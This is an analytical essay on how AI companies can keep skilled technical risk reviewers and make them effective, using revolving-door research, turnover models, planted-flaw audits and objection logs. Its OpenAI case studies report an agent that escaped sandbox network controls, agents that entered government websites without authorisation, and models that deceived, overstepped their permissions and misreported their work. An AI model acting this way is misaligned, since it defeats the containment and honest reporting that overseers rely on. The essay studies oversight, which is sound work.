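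Others left OpenAI altogether. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, had earlier led teams working on safety and on alignment with the company's mission. He announced his departure in July 2026 after almost nine years. He had been considering leaving for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab, according to Expansión (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that David Robinson, who criticised the company's safety culture in The Atlantic, had also quit.

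| Person | Move | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Madry | From preparedness to research on reasoning, July 2024 | OpenAI |
| Candela | Out of the preparedness lead, within a year of starting | Apparently Candela |
| Scandinaro | From Anthropic to head of preparedness at OpenAI, February 2026 | Scandinaro |
| Scandinaro | To work on AI self-improvement, reported in August 2026 | Not public |
| Achiam | Left OpenAI, July 2026 | Achiam |
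| Robinson | Left OpenAI, reported in October 2026 | Robinson |

The last column is less certain than it looks, because companies and departing staff both have reasons to be polite. An unnamed source told Axios that people saw that summer's departures from OpenAI, which included commercial executives, as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

Only Madry clearly went from a risk post to ordinary research, and his employer sent him there, so these cases are weak evidence that technical risk staff return to research by choice. Junior reviewers may well do so without newspapers reporting it. Madry's case shows that a company can lose a good reviewer to research even if the reviewer doesn't want to go, and a retention bonus would not prevent that.

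The stronger pattern is that none of them stayed long. Madry led preparedness for about nine months and Candela for less than a year. If Scandinaro had changed jobs by August, as the press reported, he led it for about six months.

### What short stays cost

Suppose that reviewers leave at a constant rate, so that someone who has been on the team for three years is as likely to leave next month as someone who arrived last week. Suppose also that a novice replaces each leaver at once. The chance that a new reviewer stays longer than some time *t* is then e^(−*t* ÷ average stay), where e is about 2.718. Once the team has been running for long enough, the same expression gives the share of its current members who have been there longer than *t*. If *t* is the time a novice needs to learn the job, then:

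*share of staff past their learning period = e^(−learning time ÷ average stay)*

| Average stay | 3 months to learn | 9 months to learn | 18 months to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% | 47% | 22% |
| 1.5 years | 85% | 61% | 37% |
| 2 years | 88% | 69% | 47% |
| 4 years | 94% | 83% | 69% |

If team members need nine months to learn the job and stay for 18 months on average, 61% of them will be past the learning period. If the average stay is four years, the share is 83%. Because the share depends only on the ratio of the two times, halving the learning time raises it as much as doubling the average stay. Good handover notes and a file of past reviews may therefore be a cheaper remedy than higher pay.

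Turnover is a particular problem for small teams because all their members can be novices at once. If people stay a year and a half on average and take nine months to learn the job, both members of a two-person team will be novices about 15% of the time, assuming they come and go independently. With an average stay of four years, this falls to 3%. Vacancies make things worse. If people stay a year and a half on average and each post is then empty for four months, an experienced person will fill it only half the time.

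The formula also assumes that a reviewer's knowledge stays useful, which is doubtful in this field. Suppose that reviewers who do no research lose touch with the field after three years, a figure invented for illustration. The useful reviewers are then those who have been on the team for between nine months and three years. They make up 47% of a team with an average stay of 18 months, but only 36% of a team with an average stay of four years. On these assumptions, persuading reviewers to stay longer would make the team worse unless they also kept doing research.

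Long stays can also make a reviewer worse at judging the people she reviews. Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016) found in *Rating Analysts* that credit-rating analysts, who assess how likely companies are to repay their debts, became more optimistic and less accurate the longer they covered the same company. A risk team can reduce this effect without losing anyone by rotating reviewers among research teams.

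### Does the prospect of a better job weaken scrutiny?

"Revolving door" is a common name for the movement of staff between watchdogs and the organisations they watch. Economists have studied it mostly in settings with records of each decision and where the decision-maker went next.

Tabakovic and Wollmann linked 1,023,669 patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office sends each application to a specialist group, which assigns it to an examiner roughly at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. Supervisors had to approve junior examiners' decisions, but usually did so with little scrutiny.

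Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure accounts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's general success. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode area as their future employer, presumably because they might have worked for one of those. The bias was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Later patents cited these generous grants 21% to 27% less often than other patents, which suggests the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

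Examiners may have come to admire certain firms for their good applications and then gone to work for them. To test this explanation, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where each examiner had studied, which was settled before any application arrived. Examiners who left for law firms tended to take jobs near their old university, and they had granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this does not prove a secret deal, since an unspoken understanding would produce the same results.

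Credit-rating analysts behaved similarly. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings of companies that later hired them with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before they moved, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of the other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

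The hope of a better job can also make people more accurate. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bonds backed by pools of loans) between 2000 and 2009. Kempf counted analysts as accurate if Moody's later corrected their ratings relatively little. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank (about 12.5%, compared with about 7%).

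Accurate analysts may simply have been more talented. Kempf therefore looked at how each analyst's work changed when their chance of getting a bank job changed, for example because banks were recruiting more people. A one standard deviation increase in that chance improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. But Kempf also found some favouritism. Analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to be hired by that bank, though optimism in general did not help them get hired.

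In an earlier draft, Kempf (2017) gave a simple model of why analysts try harder. An analyst puts in extra effort up to the point where:

*cost of a little more effort = how much that effort raises the chance of a job offer × how much the job is worth*

Analysts have a reason to be accurate if banks hire the most accurate ones, and a reason to do favours if favours can win them a job. The draft suggests that this explains much of the disagreement between studies. Studies of all job moves tend to find benefits. One found, for instance, that private law firms were more likely to hire the harsher lawyers from the US financial markets regulator. Studies of people who had personally reviewed their future employer tend to find bias. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise reports that conclusions in the literature vary with the agency studied.

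A technical reviewer who hopes to return to research in her own company has a reason to please the people she reviews. The credit rating analysts Kempf studied were almost four times as likely to get a job soon at a bank whose products they were not rating as at one whose products they were, so pleasing any one bank seldom did much for their job prospects. But in an AI company where most researchers work on the same model, nearly every research job is with people the reviewer has reviewed.

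A research leader also has a harder time telling which reviewers have been right. Moody's published its ratings and later corrected them, so a bank could see which analysts had been accurate. A research leader may never learn whether an objection prevented any harm, though he will remember that it delayed his release. He can judge the reviewer's technical skill from the tests she reruns. The prospect of working for him would therefore probably make her work hard and carefully, but also make her reluctant to press an objection that would annoy him.

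A risk reviewer who hopes for a job at a rival company is less biased than one who hopes for a research job at her own, because the rival gains nothing if she approves a bad release. But the rival can't read her confidential reviews, so it has to judge her on her research.

### Equal pay and time for research

AI companies can afford to pay technical risk reviewers as much as researchers, because risk teams are small. If the gap were $300,000 a year, a hypothetical figure, closing it for six reviewers would cost $1.8 million a year, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Small raises may not be enough to keep reviewers. The patent office introduced incentive pay partly to retain examiners, but these payments rarely exceed 10% of base pay, and turnover is still high.

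The form of the pay matters as well as the amount. If a company makes up the difference with its own shares, a successful launch makes the reviewer richer, which gives her the stake in the outcome that the 2011 bank guidance told banks to avoid. Cash would avoid this, but the company would need a lot of it to match shares that people expect to rise. Arndorfer and Minto noted that banks were struggling to set objectives for control staff that rewarded attention to risk and still allowed the bank to make steady profits.

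Companies can also change the terms of the research jobs that draw risk staff back. Arndorfer and Minto suggested paying traders a smaller bonus, and only after they had met a control objective. An AI company could withhold part of a research lead's bonus unless the lead's team had answered the reviewers' questions before a training run began. This would hardly narrow the pay gap, but it would make the reviewers' job less frustrating.

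Higher pay would not stop a reviewer's skills from fading, so the company would also have to give her time and computing power for research. If each of five reviewers spent two days a week on research, the team would have the review capacity of three people. That lost capacity would be hard to spare just before a release, when the company will be most tempted to cancel the research days. Giving the risk team its own computing budget, which research managers can't take back, would protect at least part of the arrangement.

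### Fixed tours with a right of return

A company could instead accept that reviewers will leave and plan for it. A researcher would join the risk team for, say, three years, with a written promise of a research job of at least the same grade afterwards. This should attract people who would refuse a permanent move, and they would no longer need to leave early to get a research job before their skills fade.

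Fixed tours reduce the share of experienced staff. If everyone stays for the same time and starting dates are evenly spread, the share of staff past their learning period is one minus the learning time divided by the length of the tour. With nine months to learn, that share is 50% for an 18-month tour, 63% for two years and 75% for three years. The 50% is lower than the 61% in the earlier calculation, which had the same average stay, because some people there stayed for many years. Tours much shorter than two years would leave the team with too many beginners.

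The right of return also makes reviewers more independent, because they no longer need to please a research leader to get their next job. The guarantee should therefore come from someone other than the leaders they review and should not depend on those leaders' opinions of them. A guaranteed job would weaken the incentive that Kempf measured, because reviewers who are certain of their next job gain less by proving their skill. That seems acceptable, since the company can reward good reviews directly.

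Research teams would bear some of the burden. A reviewer returning after three years might need several months to catch up, and research managers would be paying for someone they did not choose.

### Cooling-off periods and second looks

A cooling-off period bars a reviewer from certain jobs for some time after she leaves the risk team. Kempf thought a broad ban would do more damage than one covering only employers the analyst had recently rated, because a broad ban would remove more of the incentive to do good work. Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found the strongest evidence of bias, also warned against concluding that governments should restrict examiners' later jobs, because talented people might never join the patent office if they could not leave for the work that suits them best.

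The warning applies more strongly to AI companies. A researcher would probably refuse a risk job if she knew that two years in it meant another year away from the main model. A narrow ban, which kept her only from teams whose decisions she had reviewed in the past year, would be less severe than a broad one in a company with many separate projects, but almost as severe in a company with one main model.

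US law has a milder alternative. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, rating agencies must disclose when an analyst moves to an organisation whose debt the analyst helped to rate, and must look back at the analyst's earlier work. When a reviewer joins a team she has reviewed, an AI company could similarly ask a second technical reviewer to re-examine her last year of approvals for that team. She would not lose the job offer, and she would know in advance that someone would check her approvals. The check takes perhaps a week or two of an expert's time. It can come too late to stop a release, but the company can still restrict or retrain a model that it approved too easily.

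### Promotion for good objections

A study of Moody's shows how hard it is to reward reviewers for being right without also punishing them for being severe. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues, 2018) traced the careers of 177 Moody's analysts who rated the debt of 1,843 companies between 2002 and 2011. It measured accuracy partly by whether the rival agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) later moved its rating towards the Moody's analyst's, and pessimism by whether an analyst downgraded companies when S&P did not, or gave lower ratings than a statistical model predicted.

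An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy made an analyst 35% to 66% more likely to have a good career outcome, such as promotion. But among equally accurate analysts, the same increase in pessimism made a good outcome about 30% less likely. Analysts whose downgrades caused the sharpest falls in share prices also did worse, although a sharp fall suggests that they had given investors important information. A company that Moody's had downgraded was about 50% more likely to have a new analyst the following year.

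Moody's was paid by the companies it rated, and Kisgen and colleagues conclude that it balanced investors' wish for accurate ratings against those companies' wish for high ones. Managers in an AI company have to balance safety against release dates, so they may promote skilled reviewers but pass over the ones who object most, perhaps without noticing the pattern. A company could check for this every year or two by comparing the promotions of reviewers who often object with those of equally skilled reviewers who rarely do, although a team of six would provide very little data.

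Deciding which objections were good is even harder. Moody's analysts produced thousands of ratings that could later be compared with market outcomes, whereas a technical reviewer may raise 20 serious objections a year. Later evidence shows whether some of these were right, mainly objections that a test understated what a model can do. A small panel could wait a year, reread the reviewer's objections in light of what has happened since, and advise on her promotion. The panel should give credit for well-argued objections that turned out to be wrong, or reviewers will raise only safe ones.

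Two rules that are easier to adopt would help in the meantime. Research leaders should have no say in which reviewer they get next, so that no reviewer loses an assignment over an unwelcome finding. Reviewers should also have the same grades and titles as researchers, because a risk team of six has only one senior post, and ambitious reviewers who can't get it will seek promotion in research.

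## How can a board or regulator tell whether challenge is effective?

A board has to judge whether the second line as a whole changes what the company trains and releases. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, wrote that "a pattern of actual instances" in which a bank appropriately changed a model or its use as a result of validation may demonstrate reviewers' influence. They also suggested judging the validation process by its documentation, the issues that objective people identified, and what management did about them.

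The agencies dropped the sentence about a pattern when they rewrote the guidance in April 2026. In the closest passage in the new text, the Federal Reserve and OCC say that good documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

### Counting the changes

A record of changes is easy to misread. The four companies in this table are invented, and each made 50 training and deployment decisions in a year.

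| Company | Flawed first drafts | Changes after review | Flawed decisions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, strong reviewers | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Poor drafts, weak reviewers | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Perfect drafts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor drafts, silent reviewers | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A board that saw only the number of changes reviewers prompted could not tell the safest companies from the most dangerous ones. This is even harder when a company makes few major decisions. Suppose it makes 20 a year, 5% of first drafts are flawed, and reviewers get half of the flaws corrected. The chance of a year with no changes is about 60%. If 30% of drafts were flawed, it would be about 4%. So a year without changes should worry a board only if it has some other reason to think that first drafts are often poor.

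If a board counts the changes that reviewers prompt, people who know this can inflate the number. Reviewers can ask for trivial changes, and a research team can leave an obvious mistake in a draft for them to find. The count also leaves out cases where a reviewer talks a researcher out of a bad idea before he writes it down.

The regulators' standard was stricter than a count of changes, because a change had to be appropriate and had to result from validation. To check whether a change was an improvement, they described parallel outcomes analysis, in which a bank tests the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model against what happened. An AI company could do something similar by saving a copy of the model before making a change that a reviewer demanded, then running the same tests on both versions. This would work for a change in training but not for a delay, which leaves no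 second version to compare.

It is harder to establish whether the review caused the change. The researchers may have been planning it anyway, and afterwards both they and the reviewers have reasons to claim the credit.

### Planted flaws

A board can test its reviewers by planting known flaws in the files they review. Internal audit, with help from a researcher outside the team under review, could insert ten flaws across the files for several real decisions. Suppose the reviewers notice seven, report five of those, and managers act on two. The reviewers found most of the flaws, but managers ignored three of the five reports, so hiring more experts would not fix the main problem. Ten flaws give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who finds seven might have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

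The kinds of flaws reviewers catch matter as much as the number, so the board should see separate results for each kind. Spotting a score from the wrong version of the model requires careful reading, while spotting badly chosen tools in a hacking test requires an understanding of elicitation.

The easiest way to cheat on a test that uses planted flaws is to warn the reviewers. The person who writes the flaws can also make them too easy to find, and reviewers who learn that person's style may start looking for planted flaws instead of real ones. Managers must not know which flaws are planted, or they will act on every report of one. Someone therefore has to keep a sealed list of the planted flaws and open it before anybody signs a real decision.

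The nearest examples in AI test something slightly different. Model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault, can test investigators but not the people who approve releases. OpenAI runs teams of its strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet or escape from their sandboxes, which tests containment and perhaps monitoring.

Real incidents can serve as unplanned tests. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got round the network controls and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A board could ask, without understanding the model, whether OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied here and, if so, what happened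 during the other two hours.

### A second review of a sample

Planted flaws are artificial, so a board should also have outside experts review some real decisions again. The experts should see the same files the internal reviewers saw and write down their findings before reading the internal reviewers' findings.

Suppose the outsiders find ten serious flaws, and the internal reviewers had already caught six. The best estimate is that the internal reviewers catch about 60% of serious flaws, though with so few cases the true figure could be from 26% to 88%. The estimate is probably too high, because outsiders are likely to find the easier flaws. If the outsiders find nothing wrong in 20 randomly chosen files, the internal reviewers may still have missed a serious flaw in up to 13.9% of decisions.

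A company can defeat this test by choosing the sample itself, tidying the files first or hiring a friendly reviewer. The board should therefore draw the sample at random, add the year's most consequential decisions, and require copies of the files as they stood on the day of each decision. Even honest outsiders may share the company's blind spots if they trained in the same laboratories.

Parts of this have been done before. Moody's had a separate team correct its analysts' ratings, and METR has read unredacted drafts of Anthropic's internal reviews. But METR did not draw a random sample of Anthropic's decisions, so its work is evidence about the quality of particular reviews, and much weaker evidence about how often the company's reviewers miss something.

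Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and use evidence such as governance records and staff interviews to examine how the company makes decisions. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level one the peak of current practice, recommended level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and thought levels three and four were not yet feasible.

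An audit of a single model cannot show whether challenge works, because that depends on the organisation. A regulator should probably ask for at least level two, and should not treat a level-one report as an assessment of the company's second line.

The regulator also has to decide whether to believe the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the US audit regulator, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

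### Objections and overrulings on the record

After a release goes badly, many people remember having had doubts. A log of objections prevents this hindsight if reviewers record each one before anyone knows the outcome. A useful entry includes the expected problem, a rough probability and the evidence that would settle the matter. For example, "I think there is a 40% chance that outside testers will get past the cyber safeguards within a month" can be checked later, unlike "I have concerns about the evaluation", which could fit almost any outcome.

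A dated log also helps show whether a reviewer's objection caused a change. If a reviewer objected on 3 May, the release plan was unchanged on 10 May, and the team cited her log entry when it rebuilt the test on 12 May, the board has good evidence that she changed the decision.

Reviewers can game a log of objections by objecting to everything. A reviewer who objects to all 20 of a year's decisions will have objected to every one that failed, so the board must also count the sound decisions she objected to. Research leaders can game the log by settling disputes in conversation, which keeps them out of it, or by persuading a reviewer to withdraw an entry. The log should keep withdrawn objections and the reason for each withdrawal, and research leaders should not be able to edit it. Lawyers may also discourage frank entries because a court could read them.

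When an executive overrules an objection, the record should name the executive, give the reason and set a date for checking whether the reason held up. The 2011 bank guidance similarly called for the reasons behind overrides of a model's output. If overruled objections later prove right more often than accepted ones, the company is probably overruling the wrong objections.

Executives who overrule objections will be tempted to write every time that the remaining risk is acceptable. A board can detect this with little effort by taking ten overruled objections, separating them from the reasons given for overruling them, and asking someone outside the team to match them up again. If that person can't, the reasons were boilerplate.

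The public record holds only fragments of such a system, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report before and after its revision.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. This looks like the kind of case the bank regulators had in mind, because the company changed a deployment decision after internal tests.

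Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, in tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always tell users accurately what it had or had not done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to external tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not identify the evaluations. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on describing its work to the user.

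Press reports differ on who found the problems. Anews credits researchers who raised concerns during internal testing, and Siasat's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* also credits OpenAI's researchers. Mint credits the safety team. These accounts are not independent, because they draw on the same Wall Street Journal report and on Jain's statements. Both descriptions could be true, since OpenAI's safety staff sit within its research organisation.

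The difference matters for judging the second line. If the researchers who trained the model decided that it wasn't ready, the first line did its job and nobody had to challenge it. If safety staff objected while the product team still wanted an October launch, and the company then gave way, the case is strong evidence of the safety staff's influence. The model may also have failed a test with a fixed threshold. The OpenAI safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says that OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model before internal use, and the company may have applied a similar gate before release.

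Outside pressure could have produced the same decision. OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after its agents entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. If, under that pressure, a company with effective reviewers had a 90% chance of holding this model back and a company with ineffective ones had a 60% chance, an observer who began at even odds should be only 60% confident that OpenAI's reviewers are effective.

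In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for making a commercially painful decision just before its developer conference. He doubts the announcement was a publicity stunt, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But he objects that a private company made the decision alone and that the public has to take its word about what it will do next.

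OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra makes the case harder to interpret. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. A director could find out by asking what threshold applied to each model and when it was written down. She should also ask for the first written objection to GPT-6.1, its author, and the release plan on that date.

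### What current rules give a regulator to check

The rules for AI companies rely heavily on documents that the companies write themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework covering, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out ways for developers to comply with the AI Act, similarly requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

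These provisions help a reviewer with little research experience because she can point to a threshold that the company is required to have. They do less to ensure competent assessment, since a company can publish a clear threshold and then let someone unqualified decide that a model falls below it.

California's duty to comply could matter more for reviewers. If a company promises in its framework that people with research experience will review every major training run, or that any reviewer may take an objection to the board, a regulator can ask for the reviewers' names and the log of objections. A company can avoid this by promising less. OpenAI said in November that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group, and a framework that used the same words would be almost impossible to break.

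METR counted twelve published safety frameworks in December 2025. All of them had some provision for accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. A reviewer at one of the other companies would have no written rule to cite when arguing for a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also grades twelve companies, using 65 weighted criteria under four headings, one of which is risk governance. A regulator could use a similar scorecard to compare what companies promise about reviewers' skills, resources and right to object, but it would still need the tests above to learn whether they keep those promises.

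The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor with access to the objection log could carry out the second review of a sample, and the committee could receive the results directly rather than through research managers. An auditor who checked only that a review had taken place would have found little wrong at Société Générale, where control staff mostly followed their procedures.
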